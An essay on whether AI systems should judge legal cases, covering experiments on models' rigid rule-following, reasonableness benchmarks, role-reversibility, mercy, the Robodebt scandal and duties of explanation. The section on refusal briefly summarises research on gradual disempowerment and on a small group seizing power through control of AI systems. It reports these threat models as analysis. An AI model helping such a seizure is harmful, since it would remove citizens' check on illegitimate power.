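*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Katz and Zamir gave short fictional cases to three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the models' decisions with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. For example, a lease might let a landlord evict anyone who pays late, and a tenant might pay a day late because she was in hospital.

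Unlike the models, the people balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when instructed to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Their decisions also varied far less than people's.

Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference, whereas people are more responsive to both. Lawyers often expect the duty to write reasons to keep a judge closer to the rules. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) tested that assumption on people in four earlier experiments. A court using these models couldn't rely on that duty to change much.

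The models also became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the parties, or when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people. The effect of asking for a prediction suggests that the models had some information about how judges bend rules but didn't use it in their own decisions.

The models seem to have treated law and justice as two separate tasks. When told to "follow the law", they followed it, which could be seen as simple obedience. But a lawyer given the same instruction knows that the law itself contains words like "reasonable" and "good faith", which allow for the circumstances of the tenant in hospital.

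Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes a related study of contracts in which people sometimes gave up a right or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

Models do better when a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a typical test. A household bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean, and one visitor walks in wearing brand-new shoes while another comes in barefoot with filthy feet. People consider both the wording and the purpose when they decide who broke the rule, and earlier work found that models' answers to such questions correlate very highly with people's. Considering a rule's purpose as well as its wording is close to Aristotle's kind of equity. Sparing someone the rule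 was meant to apply to is a different skill, and the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments showed little of it.

Those three models are now old, and *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 128 real criminal cases. For each case, lawyers wrote out three judgments: the court's actual one, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that argued from the story on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers then checked which of the three a model's outcome was closest to.

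| Closest judgment, per cent of cases | The court's | The rigid one | The unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (a smaller, open model) | 34.4 | 20.3 | 45.3 |

The four commercial models made 53 errors in total, and in 39 of them they followed the statute too rigidly. They therefore still tend to err towards the statute, but they err much less often than Katz and Zamir's results would suggest.

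These scores may overstate the models' ability. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the same sentence as the court in 85 per cent of cases, a level of agreement that two human judges would rarely reach. All the cases had publicly released recordings or footage, so the model may have recognised some of them even though the researchers had changed the names. The test also treats the court's decision as the right balance, but a model that imitates courts will copy their harshness as well as their mercy.

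### What counts as reasonable

Sometimes the law leaves the standard open and relies on ordinary people to fill it in. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They recruited 500 people for comparison and put the same questions to about half of them. (The others gave the ideal amount.)

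The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's, but they were much more uniform. On the landlord question, most models answered 24 hours nearly every time. The models also tended to allow the government more time. People's median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation was 10 days, and the models' was 90 days. For the wait before a criminal trial, the median was 6 weeks for people and 12 weeks for the models.

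Patel and colleagues describe this as a tendency to favour the government, but the models may partly have been reproducing legal rules from their training data in response to an open question. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. A defendant who hopes a jury will find the usual practice unreasonable would be worse off under either explanation.

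### Calculation and judgement

Some critics think better test results can't settle the matter, because machines calculate and do not judge. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning". He argues that a computer can handle descriptions of the world with great skill without any commitment to the world they describe. For Smith, judgement includes caring whether one has got things right.

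Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, applies this distinction to criminal trials. She starts from *Mercy*, a 2026 film in which an accused man has 90 minutes to bring an AI judge's "guilt score" down from 97.5 per cent to 92. She argues that real jurors have to consider what kind of doubt they feel as well as how much. Their doubt may mean that they need to talk for longer, or that the evidence isn't good enough. They decide knowing that they might punish an innocent person, and she thinks the weight of that knowledge is part of judging.

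Her claim that AI systems can't weigh outcomes in light of experience or shared ideals is the weaker part of the argument. A language model can identify a gap in a witness's story and the phone record that would fill it, so it can distinguish a doubt that more evidence would resolve from one that would remain. A model trained on enough hard cases could probably also learn to excuse the tenant in hospital.

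Such training wouldn't give the model anything to lose if it were wrong. How much that matters depends on what a juror's unease is for. If it makes her go through the evidence again, a model can do that without feeling uneasy. But perhaps a community owes it to a defendant that someone should find it hard to condemn him. Better verdicts couldn't then make up for its absence, though a bored juror who votes correctly would also be failing him. (The related claim that mercy can't be automated depends on who the judge is, more than on how the judge reasons.)

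A model that weighs equity would also change who makes the exceptions. It could excuse the late tenant in every court, which would meet the objection about unequal treatment. But someone has to choose its training cases and write its instructions. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, whether a model was told to follow the law or to do justice largely determined which consideration counted. Whoever writes that instruction for a whole court system has more discretion than any judge.

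This choice is easy to overlook when the answer looks like a fact about language. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a judge asks a model whether an ambulance is a vehicle. If the model answers yes, it has given the ordinary meaning of the word priority over the purpose of the ban. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls this "normative smuggling", because a value judgement is presented as an empirical finding. In *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), Pruss and Allen object that a judge who relies on such answers replaces the court's own decision about what the law is with a prediction of what many people would say. But a judge can also ask the model for the best argument on each side and then decide for herself. Andrew Coan and Harry Surden argued similarly in Lawfare in 2024 that judges who use AI to interpret the constitution still face much the same moral and political questions as before.

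Eric Posner found in his experiments that language models followed the rules faithfully, but he still wants people to decide close cases. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said he would want a person, not a language model, to "flip the coin so we can argue about it", though he didn't claim that the person would decide better.

### A state that people can refuse

Nullification is one form of a wider check on power. Governments need clerks, police officers, soldiers and jurors to carry out their decisions, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, when hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power, commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. The Fugitive Slave Act also depended on cooperation, since it allowed marshals to order bystanders to help catch people who had fled slavery.

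In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and military service. If AI systems take over the work, citizens could lose the influence that comes from being needed without anybody planning it, because each replacement looks sensible to the office that makes it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more sudden danger, in which a small group that controlled enough AI systems could seize power without persuading soldiers and officials to go along.

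American grand juries have recently shown how this check can work inside a court system. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, and at least 12 must agree before prosecutors can bring a serious charge. It hears only the prosecutor's evidence and needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Refusals used to be almost unknown. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm that cites official figures, grand juries refused to indict in 5 of the 196,969 federal criminal matters that ended in the 2013 financial year. (Many of those matters never reached a grand jury.)

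Just Security has since counted at least 18 publicly reported refusals under the second Trump administration. Bloomberg Government's *Juries Provide Critical Check on Trump's Brand of Justice* reports that a federal judge in Chicago knew of at least three during an immigration crackdown in 2025 and could recall no others since the early 2000s. In Washington, a grand jury refused to indict six members of Congress who had made a video telling soldiers they could refuse unlawful orders. *Case Tracker Year One Observations*, from the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), notes that the public learned of this refusal only because someone leaked it.

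These refusals may not be nullification. The Bulwark's *Grand Juries Aren't Nullifying Anything* argues that the grand jurors almost certainly found the evidence too weak. In one case, the officer's own statement showed that law enforcement started the physical contact. If this is right, an accurate model that prosecutors couldn't adjust would also have refused to indict, so the cases offer little support for a special human power to set the law aside.

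Language models already refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. In its published constitution for its Claude models (2026), Anthropic asks them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents that refuse to break the law for their users. Such agents might be more dependable than frightened conscripts, but they wouldn't have helped Minkins, because the people who hunted him were obeying the law.

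To protect someone like him, a machine would have to reject valid laws that it judged wicked. Few people would want to give it that power, since its developer's moral views would then override those of an elected parliament. Human refusal has a similar danger, because the Southern officials who defied orders to desegregate schools were also following their consciences. But each could obstruct only one office or school district. If every court and police force used the same model, a single mistake about when to refuse could stop the whole state or leave nobody to resist it.

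A government can also change a machine that refuses. Prosecutors who fail with one grand jury can usually try another, but they still have to persuade 12 new people who are independent of them. A ministry that runs its own model could rewrite the instructions and submit the same file again that afternoon. To prevent this, a parliament could give control of the model to a body that the ministry can't dismiss, and require that body to publish every refusal and every change to the instructions. The check would then depend on whether its members were willing to refuse the ministry.

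## Must those who judge be people who could themselves be judged?

One of the jurors at a trial over Shadrach Minkins's rescue had driven Minkins part of the way to Canada, according to a story the defence lawyer Richard Henry Dana later told. He could easily have been the defendant. Few jurors come that close, but nearly all live under the law they apply, and a juror at a theft trial this month could be on trial for theft next year. Even if a language model applied the law of theft correctly every time, nobody could charge it with stealing, and it has no liberty to lose.

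Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, think that a machine judge lacks what they call role-reversibility, and that this matters even if the machine makes no mistakes. Role-reversibility means that the person judging could have been the person judged, and vice versa.

### Judging as something citizens do to themselves

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, set aside the usual defence of human judges, that people catch disastrous errors that machines miss. They find this defence plausible today but expect it to weaken as the technology improves, so they look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if machines judged better.

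Suppose two magistrates each fine a driver £100 for doing 36 miles an hour in a 30 zone. One drives to work on the same road, and the other is a foreign diplomat with immunity from prosecution. The rule, the facts and the fine are the same, and neither magistrate has made a mistake. But only the first is holding the driver to a rule that can also be enforced against her. On Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view, this makes the two fines different acts, and a machine judge is in the diplomat's position.

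Brennan-Marquez and Henderson connect this with democracy, where citizens make their own laws, at least through the people they elect. They think citizens should also apply those laws to themselves. The law professor Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2019, quotes what the judge and the defendant should each be able to say, neither of which would be true in a machine court. The judge should be able to say that her decision "reflects constraints that we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that someone else happens to be answering to them today. The defendant should be able to say that he and his fellow citizens do the judging, and that someone else happens to be doing it today.

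The jury is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's clearest case of role-reversibility. Jurors serve for one trial and then go back to living under the same law as the defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it. They don't claim that jurors know right from wrong better than officials do, or that anyone invented the jury for the sake of role-reversibility.

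They argue that people who could face a punishment themselves will take the decision to impose it more seriously. Evidence could show that this is false. But they also claim that role-reversibility has value even if it doesn't make verdicts more accurate, and no experiment could test that. A juror meets the condition even if she never imagines herself on trial. Susienka defends a similar view about dignity in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that when judges or citizens pass such decisions to AI, they risk degrading both the people judged and themselves, even if the AI always reaches the conclusion a human expert would.

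Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat role-reversibility as one value among several, so a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it. They also accept that existing courts often fall short of it. They don't rule out machine judges for ever, and write that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

### The rule about cutting the cake

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that a democracy needs role-reversibility as long as people do the judging. But he regards it as a formal requirement that serves other ends, which an AI judge might achieve without it. It is like the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a slice. The rule makes the cutter careful, but nobody values it for its own sake, and it would be pointless if a machine cut perfectly equal slices.

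Requiring judges to be people who could themselves be judged most likely serves two purposes, restraint and equal concern. People who might one day face a punishment have a reason to keep it bearable, and if anyone could end up judging or being judged, it is harder to disregard a whole group. A parliament could restrain a machine by capping the sentences it may give. It could check for equal concern by running each file twice, changing only the defendant's race or address, which nobody can do with a jury.

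People have sometimes preferred a judge who was not one of them. In the thirteenth century, many Italian cities hired a chief magistrate, the *podestà*, from another city for a year or less, because a local man would have favoured his own family or faction. To restrain him further, they made him stay at the end of his term for an inquiry into his conduct, which could result in a fine. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, go further, arguing that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems promotes equality by removing a kind of power that some people hold over others. Under such a system, an applicant who meets a program's conditions doesn't have to please a clerk.

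But people may want more from a court than restraint and equal concern. In the 1870s, Indian magistrates outside the largest cities of British India had no power to try Europeans, while European magistrates tried Indians every day. Even if every one of those European magistrates had been restrained and fair, an Indian defendant could still have objected that the law treated Indians as unfit to judge the people who judged them.

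A machine court probably wouldn't give anyone the same complaint, because it would exclude everybody from judging. But citizens would lose their part in the work. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes this loss central. It describes judgement as a way for people to take part in their community and define it, and argues that AI cannot do this for them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's defenders could answer that citizens still rule themselves if their elected parliament sets up the machine court and can abolish it.

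That answer seems good enough for questions of fact. It is less convincing where jurors supply part of the standard themselves, as they do when they decide whether force was reasonable. If jurors stop supplying that part of the standard, someone else has to.

### Can mercy be automated?

In July 2015 Barack Obama visited a federal prison in Oklahoma and said that the drug offenders he met there had made mistakes not very different from his own when he was young. By the end of his presidency he had shortened 1,715 federal sentences. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) have this sort of thought in mind when they argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, because someone who sees that he might have been the prisoner is more willing to spare him. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, "even in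 principle".

Mercy in this sense is different from equity. The tenant who paid late because she was in hospital has a claim to be excused, and a judge who evicts her arguably does her an injustice. A judge shows mercy by giving two years to a man who robbed a shop without excuse and deserves four, because he has no claim to the shorter sentence. Brennan-Marquez made this distinction in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he described mercy as undeserved by definition and beyond what legal rules can fully explain. The summary calls mercy "far harder to automate", which is a weaker claim than saying it cannot be automated.

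Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, lists several philosophers who don't want mercy in court at all. Jeffrie Murphy called it a vice that comes from dangerous sentimentality, and Dan Markel argued that it breaks faith with the victim as well as the offender. Its defenders include Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff. Ransome (2008), in *Above the Sceptred Sway*, thinks mercy can be a virtue, but makes the case for it outside the law. If the critics are right, a judge that can't be merciful has an advantage.

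Even if mercy belongs in court, a machine might still be able to show it. A court could instruct a language model to give some offenders less than they deserve. One could object that if the model is lenient to every robber in similar circumstances, its leniency becomes a policy that the next robber can claim as a right, and if it is lenient to only some, the choice among them is arbitrary. But a human judge has the same problem when she sentences the next robber.

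So Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need a further premise, that only someone who could have been in the offender's place can be merciful to him. This is where the argument is most doubtful. Role-reversibility may well make mercy easier, as it perhaps did for Obama, but that doesn't make it necessary. Seneca, one of the philosophers they draw on, is an awkward ally here. He wrote *On Clemency* for the emperor Nero, who had no prospect of changing places with the people he condemned. Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023) notes that Seneca's opening arguments appeal to Nero's own interests, since people honour a merciful emperor and are less inclined to plot against him. Nor did Seneca want him to share the prisoner's distress. In a passage that Levine quotes, he calls pity "a sickness of the soul" from which a wise man is free. (Elsewhere he does remind Nero that everyone has done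 wrong, which is closer to what Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have in mind.)

Malcolm Bull, who has written a book on mercy, describes it as not using one's power to do harm. He told The Irish Times, in *Why humans need mercy more than justice to survive*, that people could realistically find themselves at the mercy of a superintelligent machine. On his account, the merciful party needs power over somebody but doesn't need to be capable of ending up in that person's position.

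Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that Nero's leniency was only calculation, and that real mercy needs fellow-feeling. A machine without feelings could not show mercy by that definition. But the robber would still get two years instead of four, and he might not care much what the judge felt.

Perhaps a better reason to doubt that a machine can be merciful is that the punishment isn't the machine's to give up. When a bank writes off a widow's loan, the bank is being generous, not the software that clears the balance. Likewise, if a model shortens a sentence because parliament set it to be lenient, any mercy is the community's. Mercy can be automated in that sense, but it would be rather distant, since the community would have chosen a setting once and might never hear of the robber.

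### The syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes an objection to AI judges that doesn't depend on role-reversibility and would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. He begins with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they can predict the closing price on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without thinking about buyers or sellers. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes one of these Martians a judge. It calculates from the positions of particles what ink a human judge would have put on the page, and issues that as the ruling. A second creature, the syntax monster, does the same using patterns in existing documents, predicting word for word what the human judge would have written.

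By assumption, the Martian and the monster are always right. A human judge would have ordered Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, so they order it too. Tom asks why he should pay. The Martian can only tell him about particles, and the monster can only tell him which words tend to appear together. Neither answer is the kind of thing that could justify taking Tom's money, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably walk off "with a chuckle". A human judge would point to a rule or a precedent. Her reason might be bad, but it would at least be an attempt to justify the order.

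The monster would make a perfectly good economist, because a market forecast only has to be accurate. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that it fails a very low standard for judges, one that even a judge who applies rules mechanically or a tyrant who acts on a whim would meet. He believes that all AI systems of the present kind fail it too, because they work by finding correlations.

The monster's ruling would contain legal reasons, since it copies everything the judge would have written. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that persuasive written reasons are enough, whatever process lies behind them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi disagrees, because the monster's written reasons played no part in the decision. If a judge tosses a coin and then asks a clever clerk to write an opinion defending the result, the coin decided the case, however good the opinion is.

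Unlike the coin, which doesn't respond to anything in the opinion, language models seem to respond to legal rules. In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 gave different answers for Wyoming and South Dakota when their rules led to different results. If a clerk did that, most people would say the rule was her reason. The models also don't simply predict what a judge would do, since GPT-4o departed from the real judges in Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the model was predicting what people would regard as correct, but if it does this by reading the rule and checking whether the facts fit, the prediction looks a lot like legal reasoning.

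The model may still be only processing correlations, just as a judge's brain may be only passing chemical signals. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects this comparison. He holds that human reasoning can't be reduced to brain processes, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the electronics that run it. That is a large claim about minds, and it is hard to reconcile with his assurance that he assumes nothing about how human brains work.

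He admits that juries are a harder problem for him because they give no reasons. He considers the answer that jurors only settle facts, and that a finding of fact, like a market forecast, doesn't need this kind of justification. If that is right, his argument would rule out AI judges but allow AI jurors, and the jury is where Brennan-Marquez and Henderson most want people. He also suggests that each juror has a proper reason for her vote but keeps it secret. He isn't sure that either answer works, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

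### Who could really change places?

Most professional judges will never be defendants, but some are. Mark Ciavarella, a juvenile court judge in Pennsylvania, sent children to detention for trivial offences while taking money from people behind a private detention centre. One of the children was a girl who had mocked a school official online. A federal jury convicted him in 2011, and he was sentenced to 28 years in prison. Being subject to the criminal law himself and having once been a teenager did not restrain him.

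It makes more sense to treat role-reversibility, the chance that the judge could end up in the defendant's position, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do, as something valuable that courts have to different degrees. Many human courts would fail a test that required this chance to be realistic and not just legally possible. An American immigration judge has to be a citizen, so she can order deportations for thirty years without any risk that another judge will lawfully deport her. If role-reversibility were essential, her court would have no more standing than a machine's.

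Juries can be remote from the defendant too. The economists Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. When the pool of potential jurors was all white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. Every juror in those trials could have been tried under the same criminal law as the defendant, but this was evidently not enough to secure equal treatment.

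The jurors who acquitted Emmett Till's killers could too easily imagine themselves as the defendants, but none of them had reason to fear what a Black boy in Mississippi had to fear in 1955. Role-reversibility concerns the judge and the judged, so it does nothing to make jurors see a case from the victim's side. A model is equally remote from everyone in the courtroom, which might be an advantage in such a trial, provided it hasn't learned the same prejudice from its training data.

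A model also has an owner. Suppose that South Africa's social security agency leased a language model from an American company to decide who gets the R370 grant. Nobody at the company would ever apply for the grant. The officials who wrote the present income rule are unlikely to apply either, so applicants would lose little of the role-reversibility they have now. But if the company could change the model as it liked, applicants could no longer vote out those responsible. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private firms that set public rules in this way as holding power "without recognized authorship".

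A government could restore some role-reversibility by subjecting the people responsible for a model to its decisions. If a model selects tax returns for investigation, the law could require it to also check the returns of ministers and the developer's directors. This wouldn't work for a grant that only the poor can claim.

Even human jurors can't swap roles with a corporate defendant. In June 2002 a jury in Houston convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, after its staff had shredded documents about the energy company Enron. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury.) An accounting firm can't sit on a jury, yet hardly anyone thinks that companies need a jury of companies. Perhaps this is because jurors could have been among the thousands of employees whose jobs depended on the firm. Or perhaps role-reversibility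 matters less when the defendant can't suffer, in which case a dispute between two companies is a better candidate for a machine judge than a burglary trial.

Companies also show how easily a legislature could create robot defendants. Legislatures have already made companies artificial persons that prosecutors can charge and courts can fine, and they could do the same for robots by giving them legal personhood and bank accounts. Pasquale cites a warning from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that businesses might then use "robots as liability shields", with the robots taking the blame for what their owners did. Becoming a defendant would not give a robot any more reason to fear a conviction.

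## Who answers for a machine's decision, and what reasons are owed?

In 2017 Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, without warning her. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), the agency took the money under Robodebt, a scheme to recover benefit overpayments. The scheme turned out to be unlawful.

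Someone in her position might want reasons she can understand, a way to contest the decision, and a person or institution that bears the consequences if it was wrong. An institution can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. Applicants for South Africa's R370 grant could appeal, but no new evidence could be considered. A convicted defendant can also appeal, but the jury never explains its verdict. A government can pay compensation for a wrong decision without penalising any official.

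### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax office records show income for a whole year. To find past overpayments, the Department of Human Services relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The department divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed that she had earned that amount every fortnight.

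Suppose a student has no income from July to December and claims benefits, then starts a job in January that pays $2,000 a fortnight. By the end of the tax year in June she has earned $26,000. She reported all of it correctly and owes nothing. Averaging the $26,000 over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, and the program calculates a debt.

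Before Robodebt, staff usually looked into such a mismatch themselves, for example by asking the employer. Under the scheme, the department told people to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier, and used the average if they didn't. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, puts the invalid debts at A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

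Some people contested their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so few other claimants heard about them. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cut every debt that relied on averaging to zero, according to the published record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022.

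The Robodebt inquiry reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate them. The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell* reports that an independent inspector then found "officer misconduct" by the NACC's commissioner, who had ties to one of the six and had not fully removed himself from the decision.

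The NACC finally reported in March 2026. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not. According to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department during the preparation of a cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution, and according to Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*, criminal courts can't use the key admissions witnesses made to it.

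Other officials did face some consequences. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct, and some of those still in their jobs were fined or demoted. The largest cost fell on taxpayers, who are paying the compensation, including a further A$475 million that the government agreed to in September 2025.

The Robodebt program did simple arithmetic that was easy to check, so the scheme's failure can't be blamed on a machine that nobody understood. A tribunal member had explained what was wrong with it by 2017, but the scheme ran for two more years. The victims had no way to turn one successful challenge into a correction for everyone.

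### Rule by algorithm

Danaher worries about systems that people can't follow, even when the systems work well. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. An algocracy can arise even if officials adopt each program for a good reason, such as catching tax evaders, and still sign every decision themselves.

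Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to store books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's algorithm puts each item wherever there is free space, which wastes less room, but workers can no longer find anything unless the algorithm plans their route. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that people will likewise be unable to follow how public decisions are made. He argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces both participation and understanding.

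Danaher thinks a state that treats citizens as moral equals must let them examine the factors that trigger an investigation. In his view, it isn't enough for them to know roughly what a program does, for instance that it picks out likely tax evaders. He expects such scrutiny to be difficult, because companies and governments keep programs secret, programmers often can't say what rule a system has learned, and new programs run on top of older ones. But he doesn't want to ban the programs, because they can bring in more tax and may be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices. He also considers the suggestion that a privileged majority prefers human officials because it expects their prejudice to favour it.

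*Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* raises a similar worry, using a theory on which officials' decisions must serve the democratic lawmaker's ends and rest on matching reasons that the public can find out. A risk score of 30 per cent describes the past behaviour of similar people, and it is hard to see which of the lawmaker's reasons that expresses. The paper adds that some systems are less of a problem than others.

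*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* usefully corrects Danaher's argument by claiming that opacity destroys legitimacy only through the violations of people's rights that follow from it. On this view, we should ask whether a claimant who can't see how a program works can still spot a mistake, prepare an appeal or decide whom to vote against. If she can, the opacity may be harmless. Robodebt also supports this view, since understanding the formula did little for people who couldn't stop it.

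Human decisions are often opaque as well. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, points out that a judge's stated reasons may not be the ones that moved her, and that most people can't follow a complicated judgment anyway. He thinks it may matter more that the public can see the choice between competing goals. Researchers trained a program on the records of defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, then tested it on bail decisions in New York. In simulations it could reduce missed court dates and rearrests by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without any increase in crime. Voters can argue about which of these they want, but they can't see that choice when judges decide bail one case at a time.

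That helps the voter more than it helps the man in the cell, who wants to know why he is there. Winter accepts that individual reasons have value and worries only that people overrate them.

### Explanations for the whole public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) also argues that people who govern with computers owe explanations mainly to the political community, and to the person affected as a member of it.

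Lazar thinks power over others needs more than good results. The right people must hold it, and they must use it within limits the community has set. In a democracy, citizens authorise this power, and they can't do so meaningfully if they can't check how it is used. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter wardens at random, tells only the wardens and keeps no record. One of them orders a resident to pick up a can. She can't tell a real warden from an impostor, so Lazar thinks the order gives her no reason to obey, even though the town did choose the warden.

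This requires less of a machine than Danaher does, though it sounds demanding. Officials must be able to explain any decision if someone asks, but they don't have to describe the inside of a neural network. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rule a system applies, what evidence it uses, and whether a tiny change in the input would reverse the result. An audit trail should also lead from the decision, through everyone who authorised it, back to the voters. Robodebt fails at the first step, because the department should not have been applying its rule at all.

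Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more when the stakes are high. For example, a sick person would rather take a drug that works than one that doctors can explain. He replies that the same reasoning would excuse a ruler who governed well without any right to govern. Unlike a defendant before a court, the patient has also consented.

Lazar's account is less satisfying for the individual. He thinks a person who gets the right decision from an improper procedure may have no valid complaint of her own, although her fellow citizens do. But a claimant whom an agency correctly turns down still needs to know why, if only to decide whether to apply again next year.

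### Reasons that help someone appeal

European law gives people some right to an explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, explain that the EU's data protection law grants it only when a machine decides alone, which leaves out tools that advise a judge. The AI Act of 2024 covers some of those tools. Neither law settles what an explanation must contain, though the EU's highest court has said the data protection right exists mainly to let people contest the decision.

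Existing AI systems for courts differ in how specifically they explain their results. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but offers only a general account of how it works. Brazil's INACIA, which uses a language model to sort cases, writes specific reasons for each one. Those reasons look more useful to someone who wants to appeal, but a language model's reasons may be merely plausible. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which reveal what produced the result.

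Suppose a model rejects a woman's claim because of a pattern linked to her postcode, but the explanation it generates is that her statements were inconsistent. She will spend her appeal defending her statements. She may still win if the judge hears the whole case again, because the postcode plays no part in the new hearing. Neighbours rejected because of the same pattern will have to appeal too. Most people who lose a claim never appeal, so most of the harm from a false explanation falls on people who accept it.

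### What juries offer instead of reasons

Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and English courts have not been able to punish jurors for them since Edward Bushel's case in 1670. Those verdicts have still had the authority to send people to prison for centuries, so a decision can be binding even if nobody has to explain it or can be punished for it.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet over the murder of a leading politician. The court held that a jury doesn't have to give reasons, provided that the rest of the trial lets the accused understand the verdict. The Belgian judge had put 32 questions to the jury. Only four were about Taxquet, and they didn't say what he was supposed to have done. The court ruled that his trial had been unfair.

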